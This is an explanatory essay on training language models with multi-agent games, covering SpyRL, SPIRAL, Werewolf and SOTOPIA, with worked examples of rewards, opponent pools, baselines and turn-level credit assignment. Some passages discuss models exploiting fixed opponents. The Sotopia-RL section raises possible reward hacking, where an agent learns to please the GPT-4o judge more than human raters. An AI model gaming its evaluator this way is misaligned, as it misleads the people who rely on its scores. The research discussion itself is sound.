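Five copies of the model receive the same task, such as summarising a government report. Four see the whole report. The fifth, the spy, sees it with one continuous stretch blanked out, which is 20% of the text for summarisation tasks. All five write a summary, then each reads all the summaries and votes on which one the spy wrote.

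The game rewards voting and writing separately. A voter scores 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. A program can check this because it chose the spy. A writer's reward depends on the votes it receives. The spy loses points for receiving more votes than the average innocent player, and the innocent players share the points the spy loses. An innocent player also loses points for receiving more votes than the other innocent players.

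Suppose the spy receives three votes, one innocent player receives two, and the other three receive none. The innocent players average half a vote, so the spy is 2.5 votes above them. If all the weights in the formula are 1, the spy scores −2.5 and each innocent player gains a quarter of 2.5, or 0.625. The innocent player with two votes is 1.5 above the innocents' average and ends with 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875. The other three are 0.5 below it and end with 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125 each. The five scores add up to zero.

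The training alternates between the two skills. It improves the voters until they find the spy about 90% of the time, then the writers until the voters are wrong about 40% of the time, and then switches back.

Wang and colleagues describe these rewards as verifiable, but that is only fully true of the voters' reward. Whether an innocent player's summary deserved two votes is a matter of opinion, and the model itself supplies that opinion. SpyRL therefore still relies on a judge, but unlike an ordinary judge, this one is constantly trained on a question with a known answer. That training seems to be important, because the model lost most of its improvement on a mathematics test when the researchers either stopped training the voters or removed the spy.

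The votes are useful only if they reflect the quality of the writing. In 100 games on each of two tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the five pieces of writing, and the pieces with more votes ranked lower on average. Ten doctoral students also compared stories without knowing which model had written them, and ranked the trained model above the untrained one for 80% of the prompts in one collection and 85% in another. SpyRL was about even with a model trained with GPT-4o as its judge, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of the comparisons when GPT-4o chose between their stories. It also saved about $900 in judging fees.

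The game still rewards something narrower than good writing. Voters look for signs of missing information, so a complete but dull summary is fairly safe. It also matters how much information the spy lacks. The study describes blanking out a fifth of the story prompt, but according to the player instructions it prints, the spy received no prompt at all. If the researchers used the printed version, a voter could often find the spy just by noticing which story was about something else.

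The skills didn't always carry over to other tasks. A model trained on the summary game also wrote somewhat better stories, but one trained on the mathematics version wrote worse ones, beating the untrained model in only 41% of comparisons. A trainer should build this kind of game around the task the model will eventually do.

### Copies and fixed opponents

SPIRAL is a useful case for comparing opponents because Liu and colleagues trained against several kinds. In its standard form, one model plays both sides, and the prompt states which side it is playing. The model learns from every batch of games, so it always plays against its current version. Training lasted 400 steps. Liu and colleagues also trained other models against an opponent that moved at random and against two fixed language models, Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

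Training against the random opponent collapsed. A random opponent often loses no matter how the model plays, so the model probably could learn little from the results. Training against the fixed language models worked at first, but according to Liu and colleagues, progress levelled off once the model had found strategies that exploited its opponent. Self-play gave the best results in their wider set of games and reasoning tests.

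They support this account with win rates from three points in training.

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: win rate against Gemini | Trained by self-play: win rate against a copy 16 steps older |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The table does not establish either of Liu and colleagues' interpretations, that the model was exploiting Gemini (the left-hand figures) and that self-play kept the challenge constant (the right-hand figures). Ordinary improvement could also produce the rise from 0% to 62.5%, and that rise shows no plateau, since the last figure is the highest. The plateau presumably appeared in the wider tests.

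The self-play figures are even less informative. A model that has stopped learning will win about half its games against a recent copy, and so will a model that is improving steadily, because 16 steps is too short a time for a large difference to develop. Small advantages can still add up over 384 steps, which contain 24 intervals of 16 steps. Suppose each version beats the one 16 steps before it 52% of the time. If the odds multiply from one version to the next, as chess ratings assume, the final odds against the starting model are (52/48)<sup>24</sup>, or about 6.8 to 1, which is a win rate of 87%. Winning 51% per interval would give 72%, and winning 50% would mean no progress. It takes about 10,000 games to distinguish 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

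Testing against an opponent from outside the training shows improvement much more clearly. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model averaged 18.7% over the six test games before training and 59.5% after self-play on all three training games. Part of that improvement was very basic, because the untrained model had done worse at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player choosing moves at random. An ordinary instruction-tuned model, with no training on the games, averaged 57.6% over the same six.

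### How self-play can go in circles

Each new version of a model may beat the one before it in every game without the model improving overall. Suppose the first version always plays Rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each new version learns the best reply to the previous one. The second version always plays Paper, the third plays Scissors, and the fourth plays Rock again.

Keeping the old versions as opponents breaks the circle. Suppose each new version trains against all the earlier ones equally often, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The second version still plays Paper. The third now faces one Rock player and one Paper player. If it plays Scissors, it loses to Rock and beats Paper, so it averages 0. If it plays Paper, it beats Rock and ties with Paper, so it averages ½. It therefore plays Paper too, and later versions switch to Scissors only when Paper players make up enough of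 the pool.

As the pool grows, the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors each approach one third, and playing each move a third of the time is the best possible strategy. Game theorists call this procedure *fictitious play*, and it works in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. The guarantee applies to the pool as a whole. The newest version may still play only Rock, so the trainer needs to either use a mixture of versions or train a model that can vary its own play.

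Language models have difficulty varying their play. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors. Each time, the model first reasoned about the best strategy and correctly concluded that it should choose at random. But it chose Rock so often that an opponent who always played Paper would have beaten it easily.

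The same weakness appeared in their version of Werewolf, which has seven players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor who can protect one player each night, and three plain villagers. On the first night the werewolves know nothing about the others, so they should pick a victim at random. The language model tended to pick Player 0. A Doctor could exploit this by always protecting Player 0, the werewolves could respond by always attacking Player 1, and the Doctor could then switch to protecting Player 1. If each side learned only from the other's latest habit, this cycle could continue indefinitely.

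Xu and colleagues dealt with the problem in two ways. They had the language model propose several different actions and trained a much smaller network to choose among them. They also trained that network with a varied population of players, made up of its own current and past versions and language models with fixed styles of play, three for the werewolves and three for the village. The fixed styles add behaviour the network might never have come up with itself. After training, the werewolves spread their choice of first victim almost evenly among the possible targets.

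The researchers also trained a version by self-play alone. It won 26% of its games on the village side and 66% as a werewolf, while the version trained with the population won 30% and 70%. Luck could account for the four-point gain on each side, because the stated errors on these figures are between two and four points. The test also seems to have favoured the population version, because copies of it apparently filled the other six seats, and it had trained with its own recent versions.

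The population version won 52% of its games at a table with six people, the same as a human player in that seat, even though it had never trained with people. The self-play version didn't take part in that test, so the result doesn't show how much the population contributed.

### What speaks for each choice

Mixed or shared scoring suits an agent that will bargain or work with people, because the agent can't score well without reaching agreements. Zero-sum scoring suits games that always end with a winner. It gives the cleanest outcome labels, but the trainer needs an outside opponent from the start to see whether the model is improving.

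Games written by a model work well for general practice in reasoning, because a trainer can produce many and test each one automatically. A game like SpyRL suits a writing task with no right answer, as long as the missing information makes the writing worse. Neither gives an agent much practice in conversation. An agent that has to persuade people or work out who is lying still needs a game like Werewolf or free-form bargaining, and people have to design those.

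Copies of the model are the most efficient opponents, because the computer needs to hold only one set of weights and every seat produces training data. A nine-player game gives nine trajectories of the model's own play if copies fill every seat, but only one if other models fill the other eight. Copies also improve along with the model. Their main weakness is that they share its misunderstandings, as happened with the reversed proposals in Deal or No Deal.

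Adding past versions of the model as opponents takes little more than storage and helps keep training from going in circles. It helps less against a shared misunderstanding, because the older versions may have it too. Games against a fixed outside model would have exposed the reversed proposals early, within the first few games. But using an outside model may cost money for every game, and the model in training can learn to beat that one opponent without getting better in general.

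A mixed pool gives some protection against all of these problems, though nobody has yet measured a large benefit in Werewolf. The four-point gains found by Xu and colleagues could be due to chance, as could the pool's overall lead in the nine-player study. The failure in Deal or No Deal is a stronger reason to include at least one outside opponent. The trainer should also keep one strong opponent out of the pool, because a rising win rate against a training partner may only mean that the model has learned that partner's habits.

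## What a win or a loss says about a single turn

Outcome labels take the least work to produce, because nobody has to judge each speech. In nine-player Werewolf, they did worse than labels based on each turn's direct consequences. Some arithmetic shows why a game's result is such weak evidence about one turn, and when it is still enough to learn from.

### How much one label reveals

Suppose the Seer must often decide whether to reveal its role on the first day, and that the good choice wins 55% of games and the bad one 45%. If the model makes each choice half the time, then over 200 games it wins 55 of the 100 in which it chose well and 45 of the 100 in which it chose badly. Labelling by outcome therefore marks 100 of these turns as desirable, and 45 of them are bad choices. Labelling the turns by coin toss would be only slightly worse, with 50 bad choices among the 100 marked desirable.

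Ten percentage points is also a large effect for one turn, yet this decision accounts for only 1% of the variation in results (the square of 0.10). The rest comes from the other turns, the other players and the deal.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general rule for learning from a grader that makes mistakes. It uses the quantity

J = 1 − (share of good answers marked bad) − (share of bad answers marked good).

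Both shares are 45% in the example, so J = 0.10. In a game, J is the win rate of the good choice minus the win rate of the bad one. The average training update that separates good choices from bad ones is proportional to J, so the model in the example initially learns at about a tenth of the speed it would with perfect labels.

If J is zero, the model learns nothing on average, and if J is negative, it learns the wrong thing. Games can produce a negative J. For example, after copies of GPT-3.5 had learned to reverse their proposals in Deal or No Deal, a player who followed the rules would have failed to reach a deal with them. Labelling by outcome would then have marked the correct proposal as a mistake, and playing more games would have strengthened the error.

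Training can tolerate a fair amount of noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained models on rewards from unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) and deliberately corrupted some of those rewards. Two models that both scored 0.884 with clean rewards scored 0.895 and 0.883 with 10% noise. At 25% noise, the gap from the clean runs was hard to attribute to chance. But reversing 10% of the labels still leaves J at 0.8. Reversing 50% would leave no information in them, and the Seer's labels are as noisy as if 45% had been reversed.

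### Why the errors average out, and how slowly

Each result combines a small effect of the choice with a large amount of luck. The total effect grows in proportion to the number of games, while the luck partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number. With 200 games of each choice, the expected gap in win rates is ten points and its standard error is about five, which just meets the usual two-standard-error threshold for telling a real difference from chance. The measured gap will still fall short of that threshold about half the time, and the trainer needs nearly 400 games of each choice to detect the difference four times out of five.

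Halving the effect quadruples the number of games.

| Win rates of the two choices | Games of each choice for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | about 50 |
| 55% and 45% | about 200 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | about 800 |
| 51% and 49% | about 5,000 |

Only games in which the decision comes up provide evidence about it. If that happens in one game out of 20, the trainer needs about 8,000 games to collect 200 examples of each of the two choices.

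A trainer can't average the results of a sentence that occurs only once, so in a language game the averaging has to happen in the model's weights. Training on one Seer's announcement also changes how the model phrases and times other announcements. These changes add up over thousands of differently worded speeches, so the model can learn to reveal a werewolf early even though no two speeches match.

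The same process also reinforces features that accompany wins by chance. If the winning speeches in one batch happen to be shorter, the model learns to give shorter speeches until later games cancel the effect. This takes longer for rarer features, and may never happen for a phrase that appears in five games.

It's easy to overestimate how much evidence a dataset contains, because thirty turns from one game share one result and so contain only one sample of luck. Extra passes over the same games add no new results to average out that luck, and a large model may just memorise which games it won.

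Averaging also works only if the luck is unrelated to the choice, which isn't the case if, for example, the Witch tends to use her poison when the village is in trouble.

| Situation | How often she uses the poison | Win rate with poison | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village behind | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Village ahead | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| Both, equally common | 50% | 40% | 60% |

The poison adds ten points in either situation, but pooling all the games makes it appear to subtract twenty. A model that distinguishes the two situations will learn to use the poison more. Otherwise, it will learn to use it less, however many games it trains on.

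Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, proves that a text log may not even be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. This problem arises when whoever chose the action knew something that the log leaves out. For example, a person may have voted because another player sounded nervous. Games the model plays itself are safer in this respect because the model chooses using only its prompt and a random draw, and the trainer has a copy of the prompt.

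### What copying winners does to a choice

Suppose the trainer keeps only the games that were won and trains the model to copy them. In N games that reach a certain situation, the player makes choice *a* with probability p(a) and then wins with probability W(a). So N × p(a) × W(a) of the winning games contain that choice. If the average win rate from this situation is W, there are N × W winning games altogether. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of the winning games that contain *a*, which is also the new probability if the model copies them perfectly:

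new p(a) = old p(a) × W(a) / W.

A choice becomes more likely if it wins more often than average and less likely if it wins less often. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for any target score. For a choice between two options with win rates of 60% and 40%, the formula gives the following results.

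| Round | Probability of the better choice | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 69% | 54% |
| 3 | 77% | 55% |
| 4 | 84% | 57% |
| 5 | 88% | 58% |

Each round multiplies the odds of the better choice by 60/40, or 1.5, assuming unlimited games, perfect copying and constant win rates. With win rates of 55% and 45%, the odds grow by a factor of only 1.22 per round, and it takes ten such rounds for the probability of the better choice to reach 88%.

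The ratio of the two options' win rates determines how quickly the agent learns to prefer the better one, so the same ten-point difference matters more when wins are rare. If the options win 20% and 10% of games against a strong opponent, the agent chooses the better one 97% of the time after five rounds. If they win 90% and 80% against a weak opponent, it chooses the better one only 64% of the time. Playing the strong opponent also produces far fewer winning games to copy, so the trainer has to run more games.

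A good move that the model rarely makes spreads slowly. If it starts at 1%, with the same win rates of 60% and 40%, it takes 12 rounds to become the more common choice. A move that the model never makes stays at zero.

Researchers use the same method outside games. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the example of STaR, which trains a language model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer.

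When games have scores, the trainer can weight each game by its score instead of discarding some games. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) proves that the average score then replaces the win rate in the formula. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that both methods reach an optimal policy if repeated indefinitely. The proof for weighted scores requires all rewards to be positive and the initial model to have some chance of making every possible choice. If a game has negative scores, the trainer can add a constant to every score, but this brings the ratios closer to 1 and slows learning.

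The proofs also assume that the game stays the same from round to round. In self-play the opponent changes with the model, so the win rates change too, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

### When a high threshold selects for luck

When each game ends in a win or a loss, copying the won games favours the choice that wins more often, which is what the trainer wants. The same method can fail badly when success means scoring above a threshold.

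Suppose a model playing a negotiation game can propose an even split, which always earns 5 points, or demand everything, which earns 10 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The demand earns 3 points on average, so the even split is better. The model plays 50 games with each approach. All the even splits score 5, while 15 of the demands score 10 and 35 score zero. If the trainer keeps only games above 6 points, only the 15 successful demands remain. The model learns to demand everything, and its average falls from 4 points to 3.

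The formula for copying winners still holds, but W(a) is now the chance of scoring above 6, which is 30% for the demand and zero for the even split. Training raises that chance from 15% to 30% but lowers the average score, and playing more games makes this outcome more certain. In the earlier examples the effects of luck eventually averaged out, but with a high threshold luck biases the training toward the riskier move.

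A lower threshold would have avoided the problem. If the trainer keeps every game that scored above 4 points, 50 of the 65 games kept (77%) are even splits. Weighting all the games by their scores also works, and gives the even split a new probability of 62.5%. Keeping the top tenth of games sounds reasonable but would select only demands.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same bias in a related method, in which a model learns to predict a player's next action from the situation and the final score, and the user then asks it for a high score. In their simplest test, the data contain three actions equally often. One always scores 1, and the other two are gambles, one of which sometimes scores 1 but averages −2.5. Of the trajectories that scored exactly 1, two thirds came from the safe action and one third from this gamble. A model that has learned these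 proportions will therefore choose the gamble a third of the time when asked for a score of 1. It will average −0.17, although it could score 1 every time.

The researchers also tested the method on Connect Four, with an opponent that failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the training data came from a player that always played in that column. Stacking four pieces in one column is a poor plan against an opponent who blocks it, but the games where it worked look like good examples. When the model was asked to win, its average result was 0.2 according to the text but 0.8 according to the table, where 1 means winning every game. The researchers' alternative method reached 0.99.

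In the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, using all five million steps of data gave no better results than using 5% of them. We would expect this if the errors come from bias.

Paster and colleagues proved that asking an agent for a result works reliably only if the result reveals nothing about the chance events along the way. A win in a language game nearly always reveals something about them, because lucky deals and opponents' blunders are more common in winning games.

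Paster and colleagues' alternative method groups trajectories by how the player behaved, keeping the groups independent of how chance events turned out. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average score, so a lucky gamble gets the average score for gambling. But the method has to learn to predict what will happen next in the game, and they warn that it may fail where this is hard. Predicting the next speech in a nine-player game is much harder than predicting a Connect Four opponent's next move.

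Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) similarly concluded in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that labelling each trajectory with the outcome it reached and then imitating it does not necessarily improve the policy. A simple modification to these methods guarantees an improvement under some assumptions.

How much randomness is too much? Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the model's average score falls short of the requested score by at most

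ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where H is the number of steps in a game, ε is the largest chance that a step turns out unexpectedly, and α is the share of games in the data that reached the requested score. Each step earns between 0 and 1. For a game of ten steps with ε = 1% and α = 10%, the limit comes to 0.01 × 12 × 100 = 12 points. The whole game is worth at most 10, so the proof guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and real training may do much better, but conversation is far less predictable than 99% per turn.

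One of their counterexamples is less worrying for a trainer who repeats the loop. The better of two actions succeeds 90% of the time, but the players in the data chose it only 10% of the time. The other action succeeds 10% of the time. A model that copies the successes chooses the better action only 50% of the time, which is a poor final result for someone with a fixed dataset. A trainer who can play new games can repeat the process, and the second ideal round raises that share to 90%. Repetition doesn't help the negotiator who demands everything, because the first round removed the even split.

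Game length is another problem. If good play requires ten correct choices and the model gets each one right half the time, only one game in 1,024 is flawless. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a game with no randomness in which the number of games needed grows exponentially with length. Keeping only the top few percent of games has the same weakness. Methods that estimate the value of each position can combine a good opening from one game with a good ending from another, which copying whole successful games can't do in general.

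### Uneven seats and shared results

Most two-player games favour the player who moves first, as Li and colleagues point out, so some results are predictable before play begins. If the first player wins 70% of games, that player gets 70% of the desirable labels, and their mediocre turns get that label more often than the second player's good turns.

In a team game, the result also depends on teammates. All six players on the village side in nine-player Werewolf win or lose together, so a villager who says nothing useful gets the same label as the Seer who found all three werewolves. A shared result usually depends less on any one player's choices. If sharing shrinks the effect of a good choice on the win rate from ten percentage points to five, the trainer needs four times as many games to detect it. Filling all nine seats with copies of the model doesn't make up for this, because the nine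 trajectories all depend on a single result.

Subtracting a baseline removes the predictable part of a result. This changes the amount of noise but not what the model learns on average. If the trainer added 1 to every result, each choice would get an extra push upwards whenever the model made it. But the probabilities of all the choices must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and the extra pushes cancel on average. Subtracting a number works the same way, as long as the number doesn't depend on the choice being judged.

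Subtracting a seat's baseline, which is its average result, removes more noise when the seats are more uneven. With wins worth +1 and losses −1, the average squared result is 1. If a seat wins 70% of its games, subtracting its baseline of 0.4 reduces this to 0.84. If it wins 90%, subtracting 0.8 reduces it to 0.36. In an even game, the baseline is zero, so subtracting it removes no noise.

A single baseline for both seats would be useless in self-play, because the average over both seats of a zero-sum game is always zero.

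### A running average for each seat

Liu and colleagues call SPIRAL's separate running averages role-conditioned advantage estimation. After a game with result R, the program updates the average b for that game and role, then subtracts it:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, then A = R − b.

If the average for the first seat is 0.40, a win raises it to 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43 and gives an advantage of 0.57. A loss lowers it to 0.33 and gives an advantage of −1.33. Because the average already includes the new result, each advantage is 5% closer to zero than it would be with the old average, which makes little difference. Old games quickly lose weight, so the average mainly reflects the last few dozen results and can follow the model as it improves.

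Without the baseline, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until its answers were little more than a move such as "bet". Its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. With the baseline, the reasoning stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the average score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%. The study is inconsistent about when the reasoning collapsed, with figures ranging from under 100 to 200 training steps.

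Liu and colleagues blame noisy updates. The size of the updates stayed steady with the baseline, but without it varied erratically and then fell to nearly zero. This fits their explanation but doesn't show why the noise led the model to stop reasoning rather than fail in some other way. They also trained without a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and such a penalty might have slowed the collapse.

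### Sharing information between games

A running average needs many games from the same seat to become accurate. It starts at zero and after five games has covered only 23% of the distance to the true value, so a baseline that should be 0.40 would be about 0.09. This hardly matters when the model plays three games thousands of times each, but it matters a great deal for GameSmith, whose hundreds of game variants each come up only a few times during training.

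Li and colleagues designed a baseline called CRAB for this situation. It combines the results of the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on all the games in earlier batches. The prediction comes from a simple linear model that adds weights for each rule, each size setting and the seat. It can therefore estimate how often the first player wins on a five-by-five board with a new rule, even if nobody has played that combination. The linear model can't represent a rule that favours the first player only on large boards, and its predictions lag behind the agent's current ability.

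For one game, the baseline is

b = (K × y + κ × m) / (K + κ),

where K is the number of other games of the same variant and seat in the batch, y is their average result, m is the prediction, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. The main experiments play each chosen variant five times and set κ to 4. With K = 4, the batch average and the prediction count equally.

Suppose the player in the first seat wins four of the five games, and the prediction is 0.2. For each win, the other four games are three wins and a loss, which average 0.5. The baseline is (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.35, and the advantage is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. For the loss, the other four games are all wins, so the baseline is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.6 and the advantage is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6.

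The full method also subtracts half the estimated value of the position just before each move, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one of the won games, a turn taken from a strong position with a value of 0.6 would get an advantage of 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35, while a turn taken from a weak position with a value of −0.4 would get 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.85. An adjustment like this would help with the Witch's poison, because it would account for whether the village was already behind. But GameSmith's programs calculate these values from simple rules, and no such program exists for a Werewolf discussion. In board games, for instance, a program searches two moves ahead and, if that doesn't settle the result, plays the position out at random 16 times.

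To measure how accurate the baseline was, Li and colleagues froze a partly trained model and had it play 1,500 more games. They left out the adjustment for position and compared each baseline with the true average result.

| Baseline | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Other games in the batch only | 0.240 |
| Prediction only | 0.129 |
| Both combined | 0.096 |

The combination is clearly more accurate, but the luck in each game is much larger than any of these errors. The results varied around their true average by 0.92 on the same scale, and even a perfect baseline would not reduce that. Adding the baseline's error gives 1.16 with the batch average alone and about 1.02 with the combination, which is 12% less.

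The effect on training was modest too. A 4-billion-parameter model that started at an average of 62.5% on 13 reasoning tests reached 64.9% with CRAB and 62.7% with SPIRAL's running averages. With the running averages, it spent most of its training below its starting score. CRAB also did better on the three other models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points on two and 1.5 points on the third.

The same model still reached 65.0% when each variant appeared only once per batch, which left CRAB with only the prediction and the adjustment for position. Li and colleagues credit the shared prediction. That is plausible, but SPIRAL's method has no adjustment for position, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the prediction and how much from the adjustment.

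### What a baseline leaves untouched

A baseline corrects for the game, the seat and sometimes the position, but it doesn't show which of the player's turns led to the result. SPIRAL applies one advantage to all of a player's turns in a game, so a blunder that the opponent fails to punish can get the same positive advantage as the winning move.

CRAB's adjustment for position doesn't solve this, because the program calculates it before the player moves. If one player blunders from a position, another finds the best move from the same position, and both win, the adjustment is the same for both. Their moves get different credit only if the baselines for the two games happen to differ.

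The problem grows with the length of the game. Language agents commonly take 10 to 100 turns, according to Zhang, so one mistake on the third turn can bring the same penalty to dozens of correct turns after it. Over enough games, the mistake will appear in more losses than the correct turns do, and the model will slowly learn the difference. For the model to learn it faster, the trainer has to credit each turn separately.

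## Labelling turns one by one

A good turn label marks an utterance as desirable if it helped the player more than the alternatives would have. The game log doesn't contain that comparison, because the player said only one thing. Trainers have to estimate it from, for example, a rule, a judge's opinion or the other players' reactions. Of the 69 papers in Zhang's survey, 56 propose ways of assigning credit within a trajectory, but only four of those deal mainly with multiple agents. Zhang lists how to credit a useful message to another agent among the open questions.

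### Rules and the problem of hindsight

Labelling turns with rules takes the fewest resources. The labels often depend on roles that the players didn't know at the time, as in the nine-player Werewolf study.

Suppose a villager votes on the first day without any evidence. Three of the eight other players are werewolves, so a blind vote has a 37.5% chance of hitting one. Another villager has noticed a contradiction in Player 7's story and correctly estimates a 70% chance that Player 7 is a werewolf. A rule that labels each vote by whether its target is a werewolf will mark 37.5% of the blind votes as desirable and 30% of the reasoned votes as unacceptable.

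These errors slow learning but don't push it in the wrong direction. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* gives J = 1 − 0.30 − 0.375 = 0.325, compared with 0.10 for the Seer's outcome labels in the earlier example. Over many games, votes for the most likely suspect are marked desirable most often, so the model can still learn to look for evidence. The trainer can remove some noise by leaving blind decisions unlabelled, as Ye and colleagues did with several first-night actions.

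A rule does more damage when it rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the Seer can check Player 5, who has a 90% chance of being a werewolf, or Player 6, who has a 50% chance. If the rule rewards finding a werewolf, checking Player 5 will usually be labelled desirable. But the village would probably vote Player 5 out anyway, and checking Player 6 yields about twice as much information (1 bit instead of 0.47). Training on more games would reinforce the less useful check.

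Zhang distinguishes three kinds of turn that can all look bad afterwards: a poor decision, a reasonable decision made without a crucial fact, and an unsuccessful attempt to gain information. Most current methods treat them alike. A rule could detect a wasted vote, but one that detects a good question to a quiet player would be much harder to write.

### A judge that divides up the result

Open conversation has few events that a rule can check, so trainers often ask a language model to judge each utterance. In SOTOPIA, a common testing ground, two language models play characters, such as a buyer and a seller, who have private goals. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores each character from 0 to 10 on how well it reached its goal. It also scores six other qualities, including the state of the relationship and how much the character learned.

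Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, used GPT-4o to divide such scores among the utterances. It read the finished dialogue and gave each utterance a share between 0 and 1 for its contribution. The reward was the share multiplied by the final score G:

r = G × share.

In a dialogue that scored 9, utterances with shares of 1, 0.5 and 0 would get 9, 4.5 and 0. The shares don't have to add up to 1, so a high share for one utterance doesn't lower the others.

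The researchers calculated rewards this way for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, rescaled each set to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the three. The rescaling may undo part of the method. The printed formula appears to use the lowest and highest reward within a single dialogue, which would cancel out G. Shares of 1, 0.5 and 0 would then become rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 whether the dialogue scored 9 or 3, so the best line of a failed negotiation would get the same reward as the best line of a successful one. Rescaling over the whole dataset would avoid this.

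The judge can score an utterance only after the dialogue is finished, but training requires a score as soon as the model has written the utterance. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, with 7 billion parameters, to predict the reward from the conversation up to and including that utterance. They trained it to minimise the squared error, which pushes its predictions towards the average reward for similar utterances in similar situations. This should remove some of the hindsight from the scores, because a reckless offer that happened to work will get a score closer to the average for such offers.

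The agent first learned to imitate GPT-4o's dialogues. It then wrote several possible replies at each point in a conversation and learned from the reward model's scores. The table compares ways of dividing the result among turns, tested on SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios.

| Reward for each utterance | Goal score, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| The full goal score for every utterance | 5.61 |
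| The full goal score for one chosen utterance | 6.64 |
| Shares of the goal score that add up to 1 | 6.74 |
| Independent shares of the goal score | 7.21 |
| Independent shares, averaged over goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the full score is the same as labelling by outcome. It made the model worse than imitation alone, as it did in nine-player Werewolf. Only the independent shares improved on imitation.

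The trained agent scored 7.81 when GPT-4o saw the whole dialogue while labelling each utterance, compared with 6.69 when it saw only the utterance itself. A remark that seems generous may have annoyed the other character, and GPT-4o can see that only in the reply.

It is less certain that the judge identified which utterances caused the result. When the researchers rewarded utterances only for their contribution to the relationship, the agent's *goal* score rose to 7.24, about the same as when they rewarded contributions to the goal. GPT-4o's general ability to recognise good remarks may therefore matter as much as how it divides credit among them. Different language models gave similar labels, with correlations above 0.7, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

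GPT-4o also gave the final scores in the table, so part of the improvement may come from training the agent to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. Human raters gave the agent trained on the goal alone 5.80 and the one trained on all three qualities 5.89, a gain of 0.09, while GPT-4o's scores for the same two agents rose by 0.60. Yu and colleagues argue that reward hacking doesn't explain the gains, because they held up with five different evaluator models and five different conversation partners. That is good evidence that the method as a whole works, but adding the other two qualities barely raised the human ratings.

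A judge can label turns on a simple scale. Labels on a 3-point scale gave a goal score of 6.74, compared with 6.44 for labels on a 10-point scale.

### Replaying the game from the same point

The most direct way to find out whether an utterance helped is to try others in its place. The trainer restores the game to the moment before the turn, has the model propose several utterances, and plays on from each many times. The utterance with the highest win rate is the best of those tried, and the gaps between the win rates show how much the choice mattered.

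Zhang proves that such a comparison is right on average if every replay starts from the same state and continues under the same conditions. It measures the effect of an utterance when the current players play the rest of the game. A subtle hint may look useless because those teammates don't understand it, so the label can go out of date as the model improves.

Replays are extremely expensive. If a player has 20 turns and the trainer tries four utterances at each, with 50 playouts per utterance, one game requires

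20 × 4 × 50 = 4,000 playouts.

With a win rate near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The difference between two utterances' estimates has a standard error of 10 points, which is as large as the effect of the Seer's choice in the earlier example. Measuring an effect of that size takes 200 playouts per utterance, as calculated earlier, or 16,000 for the game.

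Playouts from late turns are short, so 4,000 playouts take roughly as much computing as 2,000 full games. He and colleagues used about 69,000 games in their main training run. The same amount of play would be enough to label only about 35 games by replay, even at the lower precision.

Replays also solve only part of the hindsight problem, because they average out the luck that comes after the turn but keep the same hidden roles in every playout. If a villager accuses Player 7 on a blind guess and Player 7 is a werewolf, the accusation will do well in all 50 playouts. To remove this luck too, the trainer would have to redeal the hidden roles in ways that fit what the villager knew and replay those games.

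The restored game must also match the original. In a Werewolf game between language models, this includes each player's private notes as well as the public log. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical replays to measure how much their results differ. If two batches of replays with the same utterance differ by more than chance would explain, something is missing from the saved state.

The method is more practical when there are no other players. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, restarts a mathematical solution from intermediate points and averages the results of several continuations. Its developers reported that it scored higher than their standard method on two sets of mathematics problems.

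The trainer can avoid most of the playouts by replaying only the turns that are likely to matter. Replaying three turns of a game instead of 20 reduces the 4,000 playouts to 600. CARL, another method in the survey, looks for such turns by measuring how evenly the model spread its probability across different actions. Training only on the selected turns matched full training with 72% fewer updates to the weights. This measure is only a rough guide, because a model can split its probability evenly between two equally good greetings and put nearly all of it on a blunder.

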